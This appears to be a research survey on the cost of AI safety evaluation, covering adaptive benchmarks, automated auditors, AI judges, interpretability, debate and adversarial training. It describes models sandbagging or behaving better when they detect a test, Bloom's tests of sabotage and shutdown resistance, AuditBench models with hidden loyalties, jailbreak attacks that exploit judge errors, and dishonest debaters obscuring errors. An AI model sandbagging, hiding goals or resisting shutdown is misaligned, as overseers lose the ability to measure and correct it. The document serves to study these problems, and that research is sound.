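Here θ is the model's ability, meaning its general tendency to answer safely. The question's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering safely. The question's discrimination, a, sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. Researchers estimate these numbers from the answers of many models that have already taken the full test.

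Adaptive testing chooses questions by their Fisher information, which measures how much an answer would narrow down the model's ability:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

A question is most informative when it separates models sharply and its outcome is uncertain. A computer selects the most informative question at the current estimate of θ, uses the answer to update the estimate, and repeats.

Suppose the estimate starts at 0 and the computer can choose from three questions:

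| Question | a | b | Information at the start (θ = 0) | After a safe answer to A (θ = 0.52) | After an unsafe answer to A (θ = −0.52) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | – | – |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| C | 2 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

The computer asks A first. If the model answers safely, the hard question C becomes the most useful. If it answers unsafely, it would almost certainly fail C as well, so the computer asks B. (The new estimates assume that models' abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.)

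### How many questions a safety benchmark needs

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues tried this on six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026). They fitted the formula to some models, ranked ten others using adaptive testing, and compared that ranking with the one from the full benchmark. They aimed for a rank correlation of at least 0.90, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

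| Benchmark | Questions in full | Questions used in the adaptive test | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, same number chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

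When adaptive testing reached the target, it cut the number of questions by 80% to 99.9%. On HarmBench, though, randomly chosen questions worked just as well. On SafetyBench, adaptive testing missed the target even with 3,000 questions, while about 556 randomly chosen ones were enough.

Even on AIR-Bench, most of the saving comes from the benchmark's redundancy. With 38 questions, random selection achieved a correlation of 0.93 and adaptive testing 0.94. A developer could therefore have dropped over 99% of the questions at random, without using item response theory, with little effect on the ranking.

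Adaptive testing gives each model different questions, which makes results harder to compare directly. Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed short lists of questions, which saved 80–99.8%. Both methods require first running the full benchmark on dozens of models, so they lower the total cost only if developers use the test repeatedly.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found similar savings with 192 models and eight benchmarks. Two of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. About ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to estimate scores on three of the benchmarks, at 1–3% of the usual cost. The errors were 18–34% smaller than with ten random questions. With 50 questions, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

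The answers also showed that safety involves more than one ability. Models that scored well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to score poorly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the same formula to look for sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. When they told models to be extra cautious on only some HarmBench questions, the results showed improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. Checking for such patterns caught 90–97% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 10%. When the models were cautious on every question, this check caught only 35%, but comparing each model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84%. The researchers did not test models trained to evade such checks.

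### What a correct ranking can miss

These short tests rank the models in the same order as the full tests, but a test can do that and still miss rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model answers one prompt in 500 dangerously, at random. It would give about 11 dangerous answers on the full AIR-Bench, but about 99% of the time it would give none on a six-question test.

Selecting questions for ranking can make this worse. Both studies removed questions that every model had answered the same way, because those questions don't help rank the models. But a question that every past model answered safely may be the one that exposes an unusual failure in a new model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their short tests reproduce the full benchmark's result, but this does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in use or that the same questions will suit future models.

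A correlation of 0.90 also allows mistakes in the ranking itself. Among ten models, the first and third could swap places, and so could the sixth and eighth.

Short tests are most useful for frequent checks during development, when a developer wants to know whether the latest round of training made a model more or less safe. Developers still have good reason to run the full benchmark before release, which is affordable if done once per model. Finding failures that no benchmark covers still takes red-teaming, often by human experts.

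### The rising cost of testing agents

An agent may take hundreds of steps to complete one task, and the tester pays for the text the agent reads and writes at every step. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 task attempts cost about $40,000 in total.

Their software cut testing time from weeks to hours by spreading the work across hundreds of virtual machines. It also cut the work of setting up a benchmark from as much as a person-week to hours. But the models still had to do the same tasks, so the software mainly saved time and engineering work.

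In the leaderboard's records, analyzed in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), testing one agent on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and reasoning, cost a median of $140 but as much as $2,829. The price depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. A higher price does not guarantee a better result. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one agent cost $1,577 to test on a web-browsing benchmark and got 40% of tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%.

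The $40,000 covered only one attempt at each task by each agent, and luck can affect the outcome of a long task. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which success fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

For a company that spends $50 million or more on training a model, even that is less than 1% of the training cost. The expense is a much greater obstacle for universities, journalists and public institutes that want to check the company's results. Hugging Face recommends that testers publish their full records in a shared format, so that others do not have to pay to repeat the same runs.

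Dropping tasks from agent benchmarks also saves much less than dropping questions from question lists. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved. This follows the same logic as Fisher information, since P × (1 − P) is largest when P is 50%. It removed 44–70% of the tasks, which Hugging Face describes as a 2- to 3.5-fold saving. Earlier researchers had cut the cost of a large set of language-model benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200. Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to drop, often only dozens or hundreds, and each remaining task is still long.

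The shorter tests again preserved rankings better than scores. With the best selection methods, about 90% of pairs of agents stayed in the right order even when the scaffold was new, but the accuracy of predicted scores fell from 0.90 to 0.65, out of a maximum of 1.

### Why safety decisions depend on tests of ability

Most agent benchmarks measure ability, not safety. Developers and governments need ability tests to choose safeguards, because a model that cannot carry out a cyberattack needs fewer safeguards than one that can. A model's rank is not enough for this choice, which depends on what the model can do. Ndzomga's filter also removes the tasks that few earlier agents could solve, which are most likely to reveal a new dangerous ability. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark when models' abilities change substantially.

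Testers can also save money by limiting how many tokens each agent may read and write, but a low limit can make a model look less capable than it is. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI measured how long a cybersecurity task a model could complete with 80% reliability, based on the time a skilled person would need. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task to about four hours with 50 million.

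AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, so an agent with a small token budget fails the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester with a smaller budget would have wrongly concluded that none of the models could do it.

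Newer models also benefit more from large token budgets. Among models released over the previous year, AISI estimated that progress was about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer who tests each new model with the same budget may therefore underestimate each one by more than the last. Extra tokens did not help on a health benchmark, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget, perhaps because it could not check its own work. AISI is trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs, which could eventually reduce the cost of evaluations.

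Cottier (2025) reports in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. This makes old tests cheap to repeat, but an attack that costs $10,000 in computing today could cost around $1,000 or less a year later. Testers therefore need to measure what a model can do on a budget that attackers cannot yet afford. Cottier estimates that doing this thoroughly might cost millions of dollars a year.

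### Automated auditors

Some important behaviour can't be tested with a list of questions. To learn whether a model would deceive its user at work, researchers used to invent a company, write its emails, build the software tools, run the model and read the transcripts. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool to automate most of this work.

The researcher writes a short description of the situation to test. An auditor, which is a language model, then plays the user and simulates the tools, so the researcher doesn't need a real email system. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can go back and try a different message. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic says that a researcher can test a hypothesis with minutes of hands-on effort. In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111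 scenarios on 14 models.

Petri saves labour, but its audits use a lot of computation. By default, the auditor can take up to 30 turns per scenario. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, Petri's user guide, notes that the auditor usually uses the most tokens because it processes the whole conversation at each turn. The full default audit has more than 170 scenarios, according to The Rundown AI, so auditing one model could take more than 5,000 turns. Developers evidently find this affordable. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

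Petri searches broadly for bad behaviour. Bloom, a companion tool, measures how often a model shows one particular behaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. A model studies the researcher's description of the behaviour.
2. It invents scenarios that might provoke the behaviour.
3. It plays out each scenario with the model under test.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10.

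The team took a few days to build tests of four behaviours, including sabotage and resistance to being shut down. It ran 300 conversations per behaviour on each of 16 models, or 19,200 in all. Few teams could afford to have people conduct and read that many.

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand to check the judge. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. They also gave ten models secret instructions, each to behave oddly in a different way, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from ordinary models. It couldn't distinguish the model told to promote itself, because the ordinary model promoted itself just as often.

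These are good results for the price, but 40 transcripts is a small sample, and the team had refined its instructions using mistakes made by the same judge models. The result can also depend on which model plays out the scenarios. For one odd behaviour, the gap between the instructed model and the ordinary one was about one point with GPT-5 and about six with other models. Meridian Labs advises users to compare models tested in the same way rather than rely on absolute scores. A developer can therefore learn that a new model is more deceptive than the last one, but not how often it will deceive real users.

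A simulated office may also be unconvincing, and a model that notices it is being tested may behave better than usual. In March 2026, Anthropic had a judge model compare Petri's coding transcripts with real ones and choose the more realistic. The judge chose Petri's 4.6% of the time. When the auditor could use real code and instructions from actual products, the rate rose to 32.8%, still below the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the two apart.

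Researchers also need to know whether an automated auditor can find hidden behaviour in a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing this, each with an implanted behaviour, such as a secret loyalty, that it does not disclose when asked.

### When AI judges get it wrong

AI judges also grade the answers in many ordinary safety benchmarks, because paying people to read hundreds of thousands of them would cost too much. Earlier researchers found that these judges agreed closely with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether they still agree when someone is attacking the model.

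The researchers attacked four open models with up to five methods, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. People then labelled 6,642 of the answers on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers tested four widely used judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time, and the judges often did little better than that. On plain harmful requests, one judge was right about 45% of the time for one model's answers and 58% of the time for another model's.

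Judges can face distribution shift, because attacks can produce garbled text unlike the judges' training examples and each model has its own way of writing. Some attacks also exploit a judge's mistakes by accident. One makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will flag about ten of 10,000 attempts even if the model never says anything harmful. In one comparison, this attack went from the most successful to the least after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

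The near-chance accuracy was measured only on answers that another AI judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The researchers had people label only the flagged answers to save money, since nearly all the others would have been harmless. As a result, they could not measure how many harmful answers the first judge had missed. The four judges were fairly small models, and a leading model might do better.

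Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, help explain why judges can look so much better in other tests. They compared eight ways of judging harm on 1,040 unfiltered answers. All eight agreed on 928, nearly all of them harmless, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 answers that a human labeller considered harmful. A judge can therefore have high overall accuracy and still be unreliable on harmful answers.

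The choice of judge could even change which of two models looked safer:

| Judged by | Attacks that succeeded on Llama 2 | Attacks that succeeded on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labeller | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Some of these differences were plain errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned a bomb. Others came from different standards for harm. One model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, which some judges classed as harmful and others as a joke. The best judge, GPT-4o with written criteria, agreed fairly closely with the human labeller, though the study had only one labeller.

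Such errors also limit the savings from shorter benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored answers with each benchmark's usual judge, so a ten-question test that perfectly reproduces the full benchmark's result will also reproduce that judge's bias.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes several remedies. Testers can collect several flagged answers to each request before concluding that an attack worked. They can also have people check a sample of flagged answers and reduce the reported success rate accordingly. For instance, if people confirm only 40% of the flagged answers, a reported success rate of 50% becomes 20%. The researchers also selected 41 requests that are easier to judge, which raised average accuracy to 70%. That accuracy is still low, and a benchmark made only of easy cases may omit subtle harms such as propaganda.

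Using several judges is less helpful than it sounds, because they make the same mistakes. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Their disagreements are more useful, because they show which answers a person should review. In Wan and colleagues' data, a person who read only the 112 disputed answers would have read 11% of the total and seen about four-fifths of the harmful ones. Someone would still need to check a random sample of the rest.

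## Which safety methods are still expensive?

AI judges need people to check them, and a similar need keeps several other safety methods expensive: interpretability, formal proof, tests with human volunteers and debate between AI systems. Research has made parts of each much cheaper. For example, an AI can now label a million of a language model's features for about $200, but testing those labels properly costs about 30 times as much, even when another AI does the testing.

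### Finding features inside a model

Interpretability researchers use a model's activations to try to work out what it is computing. Probes also use activations and cost almost nothing, but a developer can only train one to detect a known danger. Interpretability could in principle reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for.

A single activation is hard to interpret because it usually plays a part in many unrelated ideas. The sparse autoencoder, which GATEWATCH used for its monitoring rules, is a small network that expands activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given piece of text. Ideally, each feature stands for one idea. *SAGE* (2025) gives the two steps as:

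features = ReLU(W₁ × (activations − b₁) + b₂)

rebuilt activations = W₂ × features + b₃

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the W's and b's. It does so by minimising a loss with two parts:

loss = squared error in the rebuilt activations + λ × total strength of the features

The second part of the loss, λ times the total feature strength, pushes most features to zero. If λ is 0.1, an autoencoder with an error of 2 and a total feature strength of 30 has a loss of 5. One with an error of 3 and a total strength of 10 has a loss of 4, so training moves toward the second, even though it rebuilds the activations less accurately.

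Training these networks takes a lot of computation. Google DeepMind trained more than 400 of them, with over 30 million features in total, on its Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that this took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, or about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models in the study. That is at least 12 times the compute used in the final training of the largest InstructGPT model. The team also had to store about 20 pebibytes of activations, as much data as a million copies of English Wikipedia.

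Google DeepMind released the results for free, so other researchers can study Gemma 2 without paying for any of this. But a new model needs new autoencoders. For the Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for Gemma 2. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes code that helped limit the computation by taking advantage of the zeros. With this code, the computation for tools covering many layers grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

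Spending more on training a sparse autoencoder does not establish whether its features are the right ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares training budgets that differ by a factor of 100 and finds diminishing returns to extra data. It also finds that an autoencoder can perform well even if another training run would not reproduce its features.

### Labelling the features and checking the labels

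The features a trained autoencoder produces are numbered but have no names. To name one, a person or a language model reads passages that activate it and looks for what they have in common. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

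Later that year, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, put the cost of writing the labels at only $200 per million features. They also priced several ways for an AI to test a label on 100 passages, and compared the resulting scores with people's ratings of 81 labels:

| Test of a label | Cost per million features | Correlation with people's ratings |
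|---|---|---|
| Embedding: compare numerical summaries of the label and each passage | $500 | 0.32 |
| Detection: pick the passages that activate the feature | $5,900 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing: judge whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate it | $6,800 | 0.69 |
| Simulation: predict the feature's strength at every word | $36,000–187,000 | 0.60 |

Fuzzing agreed best with human judgments and cost far less than simulation, which had been the standard test. This is progress, though a correlation of 0.69 still means considerable disagreement. At these prices, labeling Gemma Scope's 30 million features would cost about $6,000 and testing the labels with fuzzing about $200,000, though prices have probably fallen since.

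People cannot check the labels of 30 million features. At one minute each, that would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Even one large autoencoder may have 262,144 features, and *DECODE* (2026) calls manual inspection at that size infeasible. When EleutherAI compared human labels with AI labels, one person labelled 35 features.

The errors that remain can be hard to spot. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A label that mentions only "stop" scores high on an older test because it covers every case where the feature is active, even though it also covers many where the feature is inactive. This problem gets worse in larger autoencoders, whose features are more specific. *DECODE* adds that two features may split a subject such as mathematics arbitrarily between them, so no sensible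 label can tell them apart.

A researcher can search the cheap labels for words like "deception" and study only the matching features by hand. This saves nearly all the human time, but it misses any dangerous feature whose label sounds harmless.

### Proving that a system is safe

In formal verification, engineers write a specification, which is a precise description of what a program should do, and then prove mathematically that the program always meets it. A computer checks every step of the proof. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or roughly two lines per person per working day. They spent nearly half of that time on tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

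A neural network has no readable code to reason about, so verifiers calculate the range of outputs that a range of inputs can produce. For example, if x and y are both between 0 and 0.1, then 2x − y + 1 is between 0.9 and 1.2. A verifier that repeats this calculation through every layer can sometimes prove that no slight change to a picture's pixels will change how the network classifies it.

The simplest version of this calculation becomes less precise when quantities depend on each other. For example, if x lies in a range 0.1 wide, treating the two x's in x − x as separate numbers gives a range from −0.1 to 0.1, although the answer is always 0. These errors build up over many layers, and avoiding them takes much more computation. Better algorithms have extended verifiers to larger networks, but leading language models are still far too large for them to verify.

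AI has made the proofs themselves much easier to produce. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) cite it in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* as a sign of AI's growing ambitions in mathematics. A computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it or read every line. AI could probably now do much of the work that took seL4's developers years.

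Somebody still has to decide what to prove. seL4's developers could describe correct behaviour exactly, and a "slight change" to a picture can be defined by a limit on how much each pixel may change. "Never help anyone build a weapon" has no such definition, because the same chemistry lesson may help a student or an attacker. A developer could instead try to prove that a model's answers never trigger a particular classifier, but the proof wouldn't cover harmful answers that the classifier misses.

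*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes the same obstacle. Computer scientists know very efficient ways to check a powerful machine's work, but these apply only to tasks with "mathematically precise definitions". Whether a legal contract is right depends on human judgement, and a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars.

### Paying experts and volunteers

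Expert red-teaming gets more expensive as safeguards improve, because each new weakness takes longer to find. If attackers make n independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, a developer needs about 300,000 failures in a row, ten times as many as for one in 10,000.

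Even the 198,000 attempts to get past the final version of Anthropic's classifiers were too few to establish a success rate below one in 100,000. Automated attempts cost much less than human ones, but even a million failures by a weak attacker are little evidence of how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

Red-teaming does not show whether a model's dangerous answers would help anyone cause harm. The most direct way to find out is a controlled trial in which some novices have access to AI and others do not.

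*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, and together spent about 22,600 hours. At $18 an hour, their time would cost about $400,000, not including staff, equipment and materials.

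Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, but the trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, raising that chance to 80% would take more than 600 people, about four times as many as took part.

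The team got more information from the same participants by recording how far each of them progressed. The AI group did better at 21 of 22 recorded steps. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the benefit could be substantial or nonexistent.

A trial like this also takes so long that its results are soon out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight-week trial, and the paper appeared six months after it ended. The paper warns against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

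Testing novices on computer tasks is cheaper than testing them in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) needed only 57 people and no laboratory. Ten answered questions over two months, and most of the others did one programming task each. But computer tasks don't test the manual skills a real attacker would need. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

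### What debate saves in theory

Debate is a way to help people judge work that is too long or difficult for them to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which one is right. The original 2018 proposal assumed that the honest debater could perform an exponentially long computation, which no real AI system can do.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed this assumption with what they call doubly-efficient debate. In its simplest form:

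1. The first debater writes out every step of a solution.
2. The second debater points to a step that is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

If the solution takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T × log T, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. For a million steps, log T is about 20, so the honest debater does about 20 million steps of work, multiplied by some constant. The number of human judgements does not grow with T.

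*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can decide a debate about a computation with s simple logical steps by reading only log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. Twenty identify the disputed step, one gives the first debater's result for it, and two give its inputs.

These theorems describe how costs grow, but they don't give the cost of a debate. People often disagree, so the 2023 paper also has a version in which the judge polls many people about the disputed step. If the final answer is no more sensitive to shifts in opinion than the individual judgements are, the published protocol would need about 20 million human responses to settle one debate. Its constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version could surely use far fewer responses, though that could still be a large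 number.

The honest debater must also write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. Debaters can avoid this by breaking a question into parts and arguing about only one of them. But a dishonest debater can then choose parts so difficult that the honest one cannot find the error, even when both know there is one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by having the second debater estimate the probability that each part of the argument is true. The first debater then has to show that one of the estimates is wrong, which is difficult if the argument depends on an error that nobody can find. The honest estimator needs about as much computation as its opponent. However, the method rejects some correct arguments because it cannot accept any that depend on very precise probabilities. An early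 version of the main theorem was wrong because the researchers had defined this dependence incorrectly.

### How well people judge debates

Debate can save human time only if people judge the remaining question correctly. In October 2026, two experiments tested this.

Liu and colleagues had AI systems argue about who was guilty in short detective stories. In some debates, one side used manipulative tactics such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. Each of 369 people judged one debate, and the manipulation shifted their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. Only 30% of participants identified the manipulative side. The effect could be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict.

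People were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but they used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each one, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke second may have been harder.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technology. They had arranged for about half of the people to start with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either answer, did not help. Still, guessing would be right half the time, so judgments with 58% accuracy are a poor basis for training a model.

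Better accuracy costs more. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65%, but the developer has to pay every voter. Keeping only the judgements that people feel sure about also helps. When Carro and colleagues kept those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but they had to discard 72% of the judgements. Liu and colleagues paid their judges $4.50 for about 15 minutes. If each judgement cost that much, each one kept would cost about $16, compared with less than a cent for an AI label.

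A developer could try to save this money by using AI judges, but weaker models did not reliably benefit from debate. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Larger panels of AI judges did not help significantly either.

### Why some checks resist automation

AI can now write labels, proofs and arguments cheaply. In interpretability and debate, checking whether they are right is still expensive because the final standard is human judgement. Formal proof avoids this expense only when someone can turn that judgement into a specification. The laboratory trials are expensive because cells take days to grow and people take weeks to learn.

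Spot checks can reduce the need for human judgement in some cases. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) prove in *How to Avoid Debate* that a judge can efficiently check a single AI system, with no opponent, if the result would stay the same even when a small share of the underlying judgements were wrong. Suppose a result can tolerate errors in 1% of its underlying judgements. If more than 1% are wrong, a judge who checks 300 at random will find at least one error about 95% of the time, however many judgements there are.

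In many safety problems, however, a single error can cause harm. If one clause in a 1,000-clause contract is dangerous, a person who checks 300 clauses at random will miss it 70% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method of this kind can work for every computation. The judge has to check every judgement when the result depends on all of them being right.

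## When does a cheaper version lose its protection?

A cheaper version of a safety method can lose its protection without the developer noticing, especially if the developer tests it with the same low-compute procedure used to train it. Researchers have studied this most closely in image classifiers, models that name what is in a picture. In 2020 they found a way to train an attack-resistant classifier in 12 minutes instead of more than three days, but a small change in the settings could leave the classifier with no resistance. Language models have since shown similar failures.

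### Searching for the most damaging change

An attacker can often make a classifier mistake a cat for a truck by changing the picture so slightly that a person would not notice. Adversarial training protects against this by training the classifier on altered pictures with the correct labels. Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

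The aim of the training is to keep the loss small even for the worst change the attacker is allowed to make:

minimise: average over pictures of (the largest loss that any allowed change can cause)

Nobody can calculate that largest loss exactly for a network of useful size, so developers search for it using projected gradient descent (PGD). A program works out which direction to move each colour value to raise the loss, moves all of them a little, and repeats the calculation from the new position. If a value passes the limit of 8, the program moves it back to the limit.

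Each step of the search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so a seven-step search followed by an update takes about eight times the computation of the update alone.

### One step from a random start

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from 2014, takes a single large step, changing every colour value by the full 8 in whichever direction raises the loss. Researchers had largely given up on training with it because the resulting models failed against PGD.

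In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) made single-step adversarial training work by starting from a random change to each image. Suppose the random start raises a colour value by 3, and lowering that value would increase the loss. A step of 10 then takes the change to 3 − 10 = −7. From a start of −5, the step would reach −15, and the program would move it back to the limit of −8. Each update needs two computations instead of eight.

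They also borrowed two general techniques for faster training: a learning rate that rises and then falls, and less precise arithmetic. They tested the finished models with a much stronger attack than the one used in training, a 50-step PGD search repeated from ten random starts.

| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original seven-step method | 87.3% | 45.8% | 4,966 |
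| Seven-step method with the faster techniques | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |
| One step of 8 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| One step of 10 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One step of 16 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |

With the same faster techniques as the best one-step version, the seven-step method took 69 minutes and reached 50.7% robust accuracy. The one-step version was about six times faster, but its robust accuracy was nearly five points lower. It looks 400 times faster with no loss of protection when compared with the original method, but the original method's 45.8% comes from an earlier paper that used a different network and a weaker test.

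Wong and colleagues also measured how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy. The seven-step method took 17.5 minutes and the one-step method took 6.3, so the one-step method was less than three times as fast at equal protection. None of the one-step versions in the table reached 50%, so they would have saved no time for a developer who wanted that level.

The protection was real, at least on an easy problem. The researchers could use formal verification to calculate the exact robust accuracy of very small networks that recognise handwritten digits, when only small changes to the images were allowed. Robust accuracy was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

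### Catastrophic overfitting

The model in the last row of the table labels ordinary pictures as accurately as the others do, but it mislabels every picture altered by the strong attack. Wong and colleagues called this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist the one-step attack it trains on but loses its resistance to stronger ones.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked a model's accuracy during one-step adversarial training without a random start. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy against PGD, a multi-step attack, fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM, the one-step attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who measured only accuracy against FGSM would have concluded that the model had become about twice as robust.

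The one-step attack works only if the loss keeps rising in the direction that the first calculation gives. A model can make it fail by learning a loss that bends sharply near each picture, so that a large step in that direction misses the damaging changes. PGD still finds those changes because it recalculates the direction after every step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending by comparing the directions at nearby points, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. During the collapse, the similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

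They could also produce the collapse in a network with only four filters, or pattern detectors. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified small amounts of noise. When they switched it off, the alignment between nearby directions rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In larger networks, they could not trace the collapse to a single part.

A developer who notices the collapse can go back to a version saved just before it. For the step of 16, the saved version had a robust accuracy of 40.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures was only 70.9% because training had ended early.

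### Competing explanations and repairs

Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by exposing the model to more varied changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD training to changes of the maximum size, and robust accuracy stayed at about 50%. They concluded that a random start helps mainly because it makes the average change smaller. A step of 7 without a random start worked almost as well as using one. The random start also stopped working when the attacker could make larger changes. It worked when the attacker could change each value by up to 9, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10.

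One repair, GradAlign, penalises the model when its gradients at nearby points differ in direction. It prevented the collapse but made training about three times slower than the plain one-step method, which used up much of the time saved.

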